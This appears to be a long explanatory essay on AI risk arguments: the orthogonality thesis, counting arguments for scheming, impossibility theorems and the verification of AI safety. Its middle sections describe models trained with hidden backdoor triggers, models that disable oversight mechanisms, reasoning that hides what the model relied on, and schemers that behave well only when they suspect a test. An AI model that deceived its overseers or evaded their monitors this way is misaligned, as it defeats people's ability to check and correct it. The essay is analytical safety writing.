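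Bostrom draws support from David Hume, who thought that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act. Someone who believes it is raining takes an umbrella only if she also wants to stay dry. If Hume was right, a machine could learn every fact, including what people consider good, without acquiring any wish to act on that knowledge.

The orthogonality thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong and some beliefs motivate people by themselves. A strong enough desire could still override those beliefs, or a superb planner might never form them. Bostrom argues similarly that even if objective moral facts motivate everyone who fully understands them, a machine could be excellent at planning and lack whatever it takes to understand them.

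The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible. Bostrom says in a footnote that nearly every combination of intelligence and goal is logically possible, but that this doesn't make it easy in practice to give a superintelligence a particular goal. The thesis therefore raises q, the credence that a highly intelligent machine with terrible goals is possible, but not r, the chance that somebody builds one if it is possible.

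Quite a few people seem to need the first update. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (2026), ran nine studies with 3,895 participants and found that people infer a machine's morality from its intelligence. In two of the studies, participants rated an AI, read about a breakthrough that made it much more intelligent, and then rated it as both more moral and more dangerous.

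Myers and Everett point out that the thesis is compatible with a correlation between intelligence and good behaviour. They cite evidence that today's more capable models tend to agree more with human moral judgments, which they attribute mostly to the companies' safety training. Someone who trusts models because they are intelligent may therefore be roughly right for now, but that reason would no longer hold if a company skipped the training.

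### Would a clever machine keep a silly goal?

The usual argument that AI threatens humanity combines Bostrom's thesis with a forecast that superintelligent AI is coming and people won't be able to control it. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object that "intelligence" means different things in the two. The forecast is about general intelligence, which is like the human kind but more powerful. In the thesis, the word means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end.

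People can step back from a goal and ask whether it is worth having, so a machine with more general intelligence than ours should be able to do the same. A program with purely instrumental intelligence might never consider anything beyond its task, but then it is hard to see how it could take over the world. Müller and Cannon imagine a Go program that realises it can't win if someone switches it off, and that killing everyone would improve its chances. If it can reason that far outside the game, they ask, why would it never realise that some things matter more than winning at Go?

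Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the machine could consider other goals but would need a standard to judge them by. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips would decide whether to protect ecosystems instead by comparing how many paperclips each choice leads to. It would nearly always keep its goal. Häggström's exception is a case where a stronger AI threatens to destroy the machine and all its paperclips unless it changes its goal, and promises it 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does.

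This answers the charge that the argument shifts between two meanings, because an agent could plan across the whole world and still judge everything by a foolish standard. But this answer is partly a matter of definition. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why the machine couldn't discover a worthier goal and switch to it. Häggström answered that if it did, maximising paperclips would never have been its real goal. That is reasonable, but we then need to know whether training would ever produce a real paperclip maximiser. Häggström doubts that people have final goals at all, and he leaves open whether some things are good or bad regardless of what anyone wants.

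Other critics question the step from possible goals to likely ones. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* accepts the paperclip maximiser as an illustration that intelligence doesn't guarantee human values, but not as a reason to assume that a foolish goal would survive unlimited reflection. *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* asks whether an agent 100,000 times smarter than von Neumann would work out that some things aren't worth doing. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip story highly unrealistic. It argues that what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive, so evolved intelligence comes with values.

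In a discussion of *Emergent morality in AI weakens the orthogonality thesis*, Jessica Taylor gives a more concrete example. Suppose you want an AI agent that can beat the video game Minecraft. Rewarding it only for beating the game doesn't work in practice. Rewarding it for exploring and gathering resources makes it much more likely to win, but also teaches it to value exploring and gathering. With that training method, the agent acquires its abilities and goals together.

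These objections are mostly about how minds come into being, so they bear on r but barely on the claim that a clever machine with bad goals is possible. Not all of them are reassuring, since Taylor's best player has goals that its designer didn't want.

### Counting the possible goals

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes the slide from claiming that AI with bad goals is possible to claiming that it is likely, or even that intelligence and goals are unrelated and almost any superintelligence would therefore be hostile. The essay partly blames the name, since "orthogonal" suggests "uncorrelated". In a small poll, 14 of 16 people took the thesis to mean that intelligence and goals have at most an extremely weak relationship. When the poll was worded differently, 10 of 13 chose an answer about possibility, so the polls mainly show confusion. The essay also gives a reason to expect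 intelligence and goals to be correlated. Nearly all developers want AI that is safe for people, and if safe AI is about as easy to build as any other kind, most of them will build it.

Showing that a goal is likely, and not just possible, takes another argument, and people often argue by counting possible minds. *Counting Arguments and AI*, by Gyges, traces this habit to a 2008 essay in which Yudkowsky considered every mind that a trillion bits could specify. There are about 2 to the power of a trillion such minds, so for almost any property you can think of, at least one of them probably has it. This is fine as an argument for possibility. It becomes a problem when someone adds that only a tiny share of those minds would be good for people and concludes that the one we build will probably be bad.

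(Most goals don't mention people at all, so the argument also needs a reason why they would be bad for us. The usual one is that power and resources help with nearly any goal. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) treats this as a separate premise, and notes that some philosophers dispute it.)

Carlsmith, who earlier estimated the brain's computing power, examined a more careful count in his report *Scheming AIs*. A schemer, in his sense, is an AI that behaves well during training as a way of gaining power later. The argument goes like this:

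1. A system that isn't scheming needs fairly specific goals to earn high reward in training.
2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal and still earn high reward, because behaving well helps it get through training.
3. So there are more schemers that earn high reward than non-schemers.
4. So, other things being equal, training will probably produce a schemer.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, apply the same reasoning to ordinary learning. Consider a network that learns to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million possible questions, each with 19,999 possible answers. In one experiment the researchers trained a network on 992 of the questions. The number of ways to answer all 100 million while getting those 992 right is

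19,999^(100,000,000 − 992) ≈ 10^(430,096,561)

Only about one in 10^(185,000,000) of these gets even half of the other questions right. Yet networks trained this way learn to add, though by the logic of step 4 they should have memorised the 992 answers and given nonsense for everything else.

Networks that fit their training examples but fail on new ones do exist, and ordinary training can miss them even when they are numerous and close to the network it finds. A team that included Tom Goldstein produced such networks by rewarding them for doing badly on examples outside the training set. They were nearly perfect on the training examples and no better than chance on new ones. In one comparison, ordinary training found a network that scored 98.5 per cent on new examples, although nearby settings of the same network scored under 53 per cent, where guessing would score 50.

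### The best replies

The strict count is wrong because it treats every way of answering the questions as equally likely. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher at Anthropic, replied that we should count a network's possible internal settings rather than its possible behaviours. Many settings produce the same behaviour, and far more settings produce a given simple behaviour than a given complicated one.

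Suppose a program has to fill exactly one megabyte, or 8 million bits. If it memorises its answers in a table that takes up half the space, the other 4 million bits can be anything, so there are 2^(4,000,000) versions of it. A short program that adds might need only 8,000 bits. That leaves 7,992,000 bits free, so there are 2^(7,992,000) versions, and the programs that add vastly outnumber the ones that memorise. By this count, we should expect networks to learn to add, and they do.

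That answers the parody of the counting argument, but it also changes the argument. In the new version, simple goals are more likely than complicated ones, and someone has to show that the simple ones are bad. Steven Byrnes, another researcher, thinks this is easy, because the simplest possible goal would be nothing like helpfulness. I think he also makes the strongest point on this side.

A network that answers new questions correctly isn't just memorising, but a schemer would answer them correctly too, so the success of ordinary learning is little evidence for or against scheming. However, Byrnes grants that a schemer must do extra work to keep track of both the truth and its cover story, and training may favour systems that need less computation.

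Carlsmith prefers a looser version of the argument. Suppose Bob ate out in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. If you know nothing about Bob's tastes, you should think he quite likely ate Chinese food. Similarly, there seem to be many ways for a model to end up as a schemer, so we should take the possibility seriously unless we have a reason to think training avoids them.

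This is reasonable up to a point, but goals are harder to count than restaurants. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates the difficulty with Bertrand's paradox. Suppose you draw an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle, then draw a random straight line across the circle. How likely is the part of the line inside the circle to be longer than a side of the triangle? "Random" has no definite meaning here until someone specifies how to pick the line. The probability is 1/3 if you pick the two points where the line meets the circle at random, 1/2 if you pick the midpoint between them at random along a radius, and 1/4 if you pick that midpoint at random from anywhere inside the circle.

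Belrose and Pope go too far in the other direction, though, when they conclude that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. Refuting an argument for schemers removes a reason to expect them, but justifying a figure that low requires positive evidence that training avoids them, which their essay only briefly sketches.

### What training actually finds

The missing piece is a probability measure, which assigns each possible goal g the probability μ(g) that a given kind of training produces it. The chance of a bad outcome is then

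P(bad goal) = Σ μ(g)

where the sum covers all the bad goals. The orthogonality thesis tells us that there are bad goals to include in the sum, and a count tells us how many. Neither gives any value of μ, just as the theorem that some network can reproduce any continuous function doesn't tell an engineer which network training will find.

The chance of getting a good goal depends on how strongly training favours it, not just on how many goals are possible. Suppose there are a million possible goals and only one is good. If all are equally likely, the chance of getting the good one is one in a million. If training makes the good goal a thousand times as likely as each of the others, the chance is still only 0.1 per cent. If training makes it a billion times as likely, the chance is 99.9 per cent.

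One commenter on *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* objected that friendly goals would make up a tiny share of possible goals under almost any measure, unless someone deliberately built a lot of specific information into it. The author answered with an analogy: hardly any of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution regularly produces legs. Gyges adds that AI training contains a lot of specific information about people, because people wrote most of the data. That is a good reason not to treat a model's goals as a random draw, but human writing also contains plenty of cruelty and deceit, so it doesn't settle which values a model picks up.

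Experiments can provide some evidence about μ. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level. The agent learned to go right and ignored the coin. When the researchers moved the coin in a couple of per cent of the training levels, the agent learned to go for the coin. So training can produce the wrong goal even in a simple game, and slightly more varied training levels can fix this if someone notices the problem.

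### Sleeper agents and signing apes

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained language models to behave well most of the time and badly when a particular cue appeared. The bad behaviour often survived standard safety training, especially in the largest models. When the researchers trained the models against examples that provoked it, some seemed to get better at recognising the real cue, which made the behaviour harder to find.

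This study was an existence proof, and it refuted the belief that ordinary safety training would remove whatever was wrong with a model. But the researchers had put the behaviour there deliberately, so the study was no evidence of how often such behaviour arises by accident. Suppose someone had given a 2 per cent chance that it would arise in a certain model, and a 10 per cent chance that it would then survive safety training. The chance of both would be 0.2 per cent. If the study raised the second number to 80 per cent, the chance of both would rise eightfold, to 1.6 per cent. That result would still depend heavily on the 2 per cent chance of the behaviour arising, which the study did not measure.

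Other experiments test for scheming that nobody deliberately trained into the model. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares this research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded every exchange between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers. After he found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the signs, and that Nim mostly strung signs together until it got an orange, funding for the field collapsed.

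Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, see the same weaknesses in research on scheming, including striking anecdotes, missing controls and descriptions of models as if they had human motives. In one study, researchers told models to achieve their goal "at all costs" and said that nothing else mattered, then let them discover that their developers wanted something different. Some models disabled an oversight mechanism. This shows that those models are capable of disabling oversight, but it is weak evidence that they have a propensity to do so without such instructions.

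A much-repeated story from 2023 has the same problem. OpenAI's GPT-4 supposedly hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots. People who tell the story often omit that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing because the model couldn't browse.

A control without the goal conflict would help. If a model disables its monitor in 5 runs out of 100 when its goal conflicts with the developers', and also in 5 out of 100 when there is no conflict, the conflict probably isn't the reason. The model may just be mishandling files.

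Defenders of these demonstrations say that one sound example shows that something can happen, and that researchers need examples to test remedies on, much as medical researchers need mice with the disease. This is a good defence of *Sleeper Agents*. Summerfield and colleagues don't deny that scheming is possible. They think there are good in-principle reasons to look for it, and they want better experiments because they take the risk seriously. An anecdote misleads when someone uses it to suggest how often something happens.

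### From examples to rates

Some experiments do measure how often a behaviour occurs. Summerfield and colleagues describe one in which researchers gave models exam questions with and without a hint about the right answer. The hint frequently changed the answer, but the models' written reasoning mentioned relying on it in only 20 to 30 per cent of cases.

Suppose a tester ran several AI agents through the same tasks and found that the best one cheated in 1 per cent of runs and the worst in 60 per cent. No count of possible goals could have predicted the gap, because the count is the same for every agent. The gap would have to come from how the developers built and trained them. (Cheating on a task isn't the same as having a bad final goal, so such rates wouldn't measure μ directly.)

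A customer could use such figures to decide how much checking to pay for. Someone who runs a thousand similar tasks a day should expect about 10 cases of cheating with the best agent and 600 with the worst. Knowing only that an AI agent could cheat wouldn't help the customer decide.

Researchers can also use rates to find out whether a remedy works. Suppose a new kind of training cuts a model's misbehaviour on one test from 20 per cent of runs to almost none. If the model also behaves better in very different tests, the training has probably improved its behaviour in general. If only the first score improves, the model may just have learned to do well on that kind of test.

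Even if a model genuinely never misbehaves in 1,000 independent runs, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence). At that rate, a model that people use ten million times a day would misbehave about 30,000 times a day. This estimate assumes that people use the model for the same sorts of task as in the test, and that the company doesn't replace it with a new one.

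Schemers are harder still to detect, because a capable one would behave well whenever it suspected a test. Summerfield and colleagues cite a study in which models, when asked, were already good at telling test conversations from real ones. Suppose you think there is a 10 per cent chance that a model is a schemer, and that an honest model would pass a set of tests 99 per cent of the time. A pass should lower your credence to about 0.6 per cent if a schemer would pass only 5 per cent of the time, but only to 9.6 per cent if it would pass 95 per cent of the time.

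## Theorems said to show that AI, or safe AI, is impossible

Several writers have used theorems to argue that machines cannot match the human mind, or that nobody can guarantee that a powerful machine is safe. A theorem seems to offer certainty that testing cannot, because nobody can test an AI system on every input. Unlike possibility arguments, these arguments try to show that something cannot be done. The proof usually shows that no method can handle every case, and the writer then concludes that no method can handle the case people care about.

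### Gödel and the human mathematician

In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system able to express ordinary arithmetic cannot prove some true statements. For a system F, one such statement amounts to "F cannot prove this statement". If F is consistent, it can't prove the statement, so the statement is true. The philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that this shows the mind is more than a machine. He reasoned that a machine that proves theorems is equivalent to some formal system, so there is a statement that it can't prove but that a person can see is true. Penrose later developed the argument in two books.

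The usual reply is that the person sees only that the statement is true *if* F is consistent, and the machine can prove that too. To know that the statement is true, she must know that F is consistent. If F captures all her reasoning, she must know that her reasoning never contradicts itself, and nobody knows that about themselves. People also have blind spots of this kind. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley suggested the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone except Lucas can consistently agree with it, but this doesn't make him less intelligent.

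Panigrahy and Sharan, in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, prove the narrower result that no system can be accurate, trusted and human-level at once. They call a system accurate if it never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know". It is trusted if some group of people assume it is accurate, and human-level if it can solve every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

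The proof uses the system, which we can call A, to construct a new program. This program takes any program P and a record of A's work on P. If the record shows A certifying that P always stops, the new program runs P on the same input and returns a different answer from P's. Otherwise it stops at once. If A is accurate, the new program always stops, because it runs only programs that A has correctly certified. Anyone who trusts A can therefore conclude that the new program always stops. But A can never certify it, because if A did, running the new program on itself and the record of that certification would require it to return an answer different from its own.

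So nobody can build an AI that is never wrong, that people know is never wrong, and that solves every problem people can solve. But the definition of "human-level" is so strict that a system that solved every other problem in mathematics would fail it by missing this one puzzle. People don't meet the definition of accuracy, because they make mistakes.

### The Ingenia theorem

Van Rooij and colleagues present a theorem about machine learning. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI from examples of what people do in different situations. Ingenia can collect error-free examples and use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet.

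In the formal version, a situation s is a string of n bits. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of those that a person might display in situation s. Ingenia's task, called AI-by-Learning, is to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, for which

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

The left side is the probability that the program behaves like a human in a randomly drawn situation. The fraction on the right is the success rate of random guessing, and ε(n) is a margin that may shrink as n grows, but no faster than something like 1/n². Suppose 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours would be human-like and n is 100. Guessing then succeeds 1 per cent of the time, and with a margin of 1/n² the program has to succeed 1.01 per cent of the time. Ingenia only needs a non-negligible chance of finding such a program on each attempt.

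That is a very low bar, but van Rooij and colleagues say that no efficient method can clear it. Their proof uses another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies examples, each consisting of a string of n bits and a label that is either 0 or 1, and promises that one of two things is true:

1. Some efficient program of at most k bits predicts the label every time.
2. No program of at most k bits predicts the label noticeably better than a coin toss.

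The problem is to say which. A result in Hirahara (2022), *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, implies that this problem is NP-hard (in a version of the definition that allows some randomness). Almost all complexity theorists therefore believe that it has no efficient solution.

An efficient learning method would also let Ingenia solve Perfect-vs-Chance efficiently. Ingenia would give the method the examples, treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, and test the resulting program on fresh examples. After several attempts, Ingenia would keep the best program. If it clearly beat a coin toss, the first statement would be true, and if not, the second would be. The tests take little computation, since some tens of thousands of examples are enough to distinguish a program that is right 51 per cent of the time from a coin toss. So if Perfect-vs-Chance has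 no efficient solution, Ingenia can't have an efficient learning method.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that anything like a human mind is "astronomically unlikely" in the next few decades, and that existing systems are "decoys" that seem human only until somebody tests them properly. They add that building a mind piece by piece wouldn't help, because anyone who could efficiently make the pieces and join them could efficiently make the whole.

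### Guerzhoy's reply

The examples in Perfect-vs-Chance need not have anything to do with people. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, identifies this as the proof's flaw. Ingenia wanted a method that learns human behaviour, but the proof needs one that can learn from examples generated by any efficient process. A method might do well on human behaviour and still fail on the examples in Perfect-vs-Chance, so the proof doesn't rule out the method Ingenia wanted.

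Guerzhoy tests the proof by applying it to a different problem. The mathematics stays the same if we replace human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The proof would then imply that no program can learn to recognise the objects in those photographs, though programs have done this well since 2012. It would also imply that no program can learn to tell light pictures from dark ones.

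Programs can learn these things because the examples have structure. Neighbouring points in a photograph usually have similar colours, and people playing chess mostly follow the rules. A learning method with a suitable inductive bias, meaning a tendency to favour the right kind of pattern, can succeed where a method without such a bias would fail. By contrast, a cryptographic hash function scrambles its input so thoroughly that many examples give almost no help in predicting the next output. The theorem covers hash functions as well as human behaviour, so hash functions alone could make it true.

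Applying NP-hardness to a single task is also a problem, because NP-hardness describes how difficulty grows across an infinite family of problems. If human behaviour is one fixed distribution and some program reproduces it, as van Rooij and colleagues accept, then a trivial method that prints that program succeeds. Nobody knows what to print, and finding out may be extremely hard, but the theorem doesn't show that it is.

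Finding a part of human behaviour that nobody can learn would not by itself repair the proof. People can encrypt messages with a secret random key, for example, and no learner can predict the result without the key. But no human onlooker could predict it either, so an AI's failure to do so doesn't show that it is unlike a person. Guerzhoy thinks a repair would need a precise definition of "human-like" and an account of inductive bias. He doesn't claim to have shown that a repair is impossible, or that machine learning will produce AGI. He agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI to be inevitable.

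Guerzhoy reports one possible defence, that the proof covers only distributions that an efficient process can generate. But that restriction still includes the hash functions. *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article in a psychology journal, restates the theorem without answering his objection and predicts that the sun will die before machine learning produces AGI. The journal that published the theorem also published Guerzhoy's reply in the same year.

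Even a repaired theorem might have little bearing on real machines. NP-hardness alone doesn't determine how large n has to be before learning becomes infeasible. The 3-SAT methods that OpenAI and Anthropic published in October 2026 beat older ones only on inputs too large for any computer, and the hardness of learning might likewise appear only at sizes that never arise in practice. The theorem is also about imitating people, and a machine would not need to behave like a human in most situations to prove theorems that no human could.

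An impossibility proof should reduce a forecast in proportion to the chance that it applies. Suppose someone gives AGI a 50 per cent chance of arriving by a certain date, and thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that a repaired version of the Ingenia theorem rules it out. If they had not already taken the theorem into account, they should lower their forecast to 49 per cent.

### Why "but brains exist" is not enough

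The existence of brains doesn't refute the theorem, though people often cite it as a reason to dismiss the result. Van Rooij and colleagues already allow for this objection, since their proof would hold even if all human thought were efficient computation. A brain shows that a suitable program exists and can run on about 20 watts, but the theorem is about how hard it is to find such a program from examples. Aaronson credited Gil Kalai with this worry about the difficulty of the search.

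Guerzhoy (2026) argues in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* that if producing creatures that use language is intractable, then the evolution of brains means that either P equals NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. He would sooner doubt that P and NP differ than believe in such luck, though he mentions that an observation selection effect could explain it. A simpler explanation, which follows from his own reply to the theorem, is that producing intelligence may be intractable in the worst case but manageable in the case that evolution faced. This would be true whether or not P equals NP.

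Children are a better counterexample than brains. More than 100 million babies are born every year, and most learn to talk and behave like the people around them within a few years. Selection effects don't matter here, because anyone can watch this happen repeatedly. The theorem allows Ingenia to use any learning method, which would include whatever a newborn's brain does. So if brains compute, there is an efficient way to learn human behaviour, at least in the situations people actually face. But evolution supplied the newborn's starting structure, and we can't learn from watching children how much of that structure a machine needs or how hard it would be to find.

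### Protein folding

Biologists have already seen a hardness proof of this kind not matter in practice. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. In 1969 Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that a protein can't find its shape by trying every possible shape. If each of 100 amino acids could take three positions, there would be 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, possible shapes. At 10¹³ shapes a second, trying them all would take more than 10²⁷ years. Yet real proteins typically fold in a fraction of a second to minutes.

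In the 1990s, researchers proved that several simplified models of protein folding are NP-hard. One model treats each amino acid as either attracted to water or repelled by it, and lays the chain out on a grid. The task is to find the fold that puts as many water-repelling amino acids as possible next to each other. In 1998 one team proved that this is NP-hard on a flat grid, and another proved it for a three-dimensional grid. A pessimist could have concluded from these results that no computer would ever predict the shapes of proteins.

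The proofs are correct, but they cover every possible chain. Living things contain only the chains that natural selection has kept, and a protein that took a million years to fold would be useless to a cell. *A Critique of Yudkowsky's Protein Folding Heuristic* says evolution found "a tractable island inside an intractable ocean". A chain designed so that its best fold encoded a hard puzzle would probably get stuck in some other shape.

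The existence of folded proteins was informative because experimenters could unfold a protein in a test tube, let it refold and time it. They could see that natural proteins fold easily. The problem could still be hard for a computer, which can't simulate a protein and all the water molecules that jostle it without a great deal of computation. The same essay argues that even if evolution produced only easy cases, an algorithm might need a vast amount of preparation to exploit them.

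DeepMind trained its program AlphaFold on roughly 170,000 protein structures that experimenters had worked out one by one over about half a century. In an international contest in 2020, the program typically placed the atoms in a protein's backbone to within about the width of an atom. DeepMind has since released predictions for more than 200 million proteins, and roughly four-fifths of them are accurate enough for many uses. AlphaFold doesn't show how a protein reaches its final shape, and some proteins have no single shape to predict. But anyone who had relied on the NP-hardness proofs to rule out such a program would have been wrong.

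### A checker for every program

Other theorems concern safety. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, argue that containing a superintelligence is impossible in principle. (A journal published the paper in 2021.) They imagine a checker called Harm, which takes any program and its input and correctly reports whether running the program would harm people. Their proof that no such checker can exist starts with an arbitrary program T and input I, and builds a new program that does two things:

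1. Run T on I.
2. If T stops, harm humans.

The new program harms people if and only if T stops. A checker that could tell whether the new program is harmful could therefore also tell whether T stops. But Turing showed that no program can do that for every T and I, so the checker can't exist.

Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice published in 1953, extends this to almost anything people might want to know about what a program computes. If some programs have a property of this kind and others lack it, no program can decide correctly, for every program, whether that program has the property. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as whether it is longer than a thousand lines, which anyone can check. Alfonseca and colleagues apply the theorem to the question of whether a program is superintelligent, and conclude that we may not even know when superintelligence has arrived.

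These results apply to a checker that must give the right answer about every program. We can still prove things about a particular program, for example that a program which only adds two numbers will stop. Yampolskiy, who is very pessimistic about controlling AI, notes in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that Alfonseca and colleagues prove their result "only for arbitrary programs".

A checker can also be allowed to answer "don't know". The theorems imply that any checker that never approves an unsafe program must refuse some safe ones. Suppose a company has 100 designs, of which 60 are safe. If a cautious checker approves five of the safe ones and refuses the other 95, it turns away 55 safe designs, but the company still has five it can use. Programmers already use compilers with this limitation. The compilers for many programming languages reject some harmless programs because they can't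 show that those programs are free of certain errors.

Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with very small programs called busy beavers. A busy beaver starts with a blank memory tape, eventually stops, and leaves the most symbols on the tape that any such program of its size can. When they wrote, nobody had proved whether about 40 programs with only five internal states would ever stop. In 2024 an online group, many of them amateurs, settled the question for all the remaining five-state programs and checked the proof by computer. The general problem is still undecidable, and some six-state programs are much harder, but people have solved it for all of the trillions of five-state programs.

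### Designing a program that people can check

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept the theorems and recommend building AI systems from components proved safe, combined only in ways that provably keep them safe. This gives an infinite set of systems guaranteed to be safe, even though no checker could sort all possible systems into safe and unsafe.

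Their simplest design adds a second program, the judge, that checks each output before it leaves the system. If the judge rejects an output, the system gives a harmless standard reply instead. No unapproved output can get out, even if nobody understands how the model works. The design requires the model to stop, because the judge can't check an output that never comes. A single pass through an ordinary neural network always stops, but an agent that calls the network repeatedly may not, so Melo and colleagues would add something like a counter that forces it to finish after a fixed number of steps.

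Alfonseca and colleagues had rejected this sort of approach, arguing that formal verification (proving mathematically that a program meets its specification) works only for very restricted programs, whereas a superintelligence would use a general-purpose programming language and take in the state of the world. They are wrong about languages, because in 2009 researchers finished such a proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, which is written mostly in C, a general-purpose language. The researchers did have to write it in a style that made it possible to verify.

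Their point about the world is much stronger. The proof for seL4 covered about 8,700 lines of C and took roughly 20 person-years, including the design. It also had a precise specification to meet, and "do not harm humans" is far from precise. An engineer could prove that a medical program never orders more than 10 milligrams of a drug, but to prove that it never harms a patient, she would need a correct theory of the patients, the nurses and the pump. Melo and colleagues concede that defining the judge is the main difficulty. A judge that looks at one output at a time might also approve a hundred steps that look harmless but together do damage.

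No general method can determine, for every program that rewrites itself, whether its next version will still be safe. But a designer can restrict which changes the program may make. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine accepts a change only if it has a proof that the change is useful, and a designer could also require a proof that the change is safe. Or the designer could let the program rewrite everything except a fixed filter on its outputs. Either restriction would probably slow the program's improvement, and the filter would help only if the program couldn't get around it.

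The halting problem is undecidable only for machines with unlimited memory. A computer with a million bits of memory and no outside input has at most 2^(1,000,000) states, so a checker could in principle follow it until it stopped or repeated a state, though this would take far too long to be useful. Melo and colleagues note that someone could check a neural network by trying every input of a fixed length, but there are 2^(8,000) possible inputs of 1,000 one-byte characters. For real machines, then, the difficulty is the amount of computation needed, which a good design can sometimes reduce.

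A government therefore can't require a test that always correctly determines whether any given AI model is safe. It could require developers to prove specific claims about their systems, and refuse permission when they can't. Nobody yet knows how to prove that a large language model will never help someone build a weapon, so a government that insisted on such a proof today would in effect ban these models.
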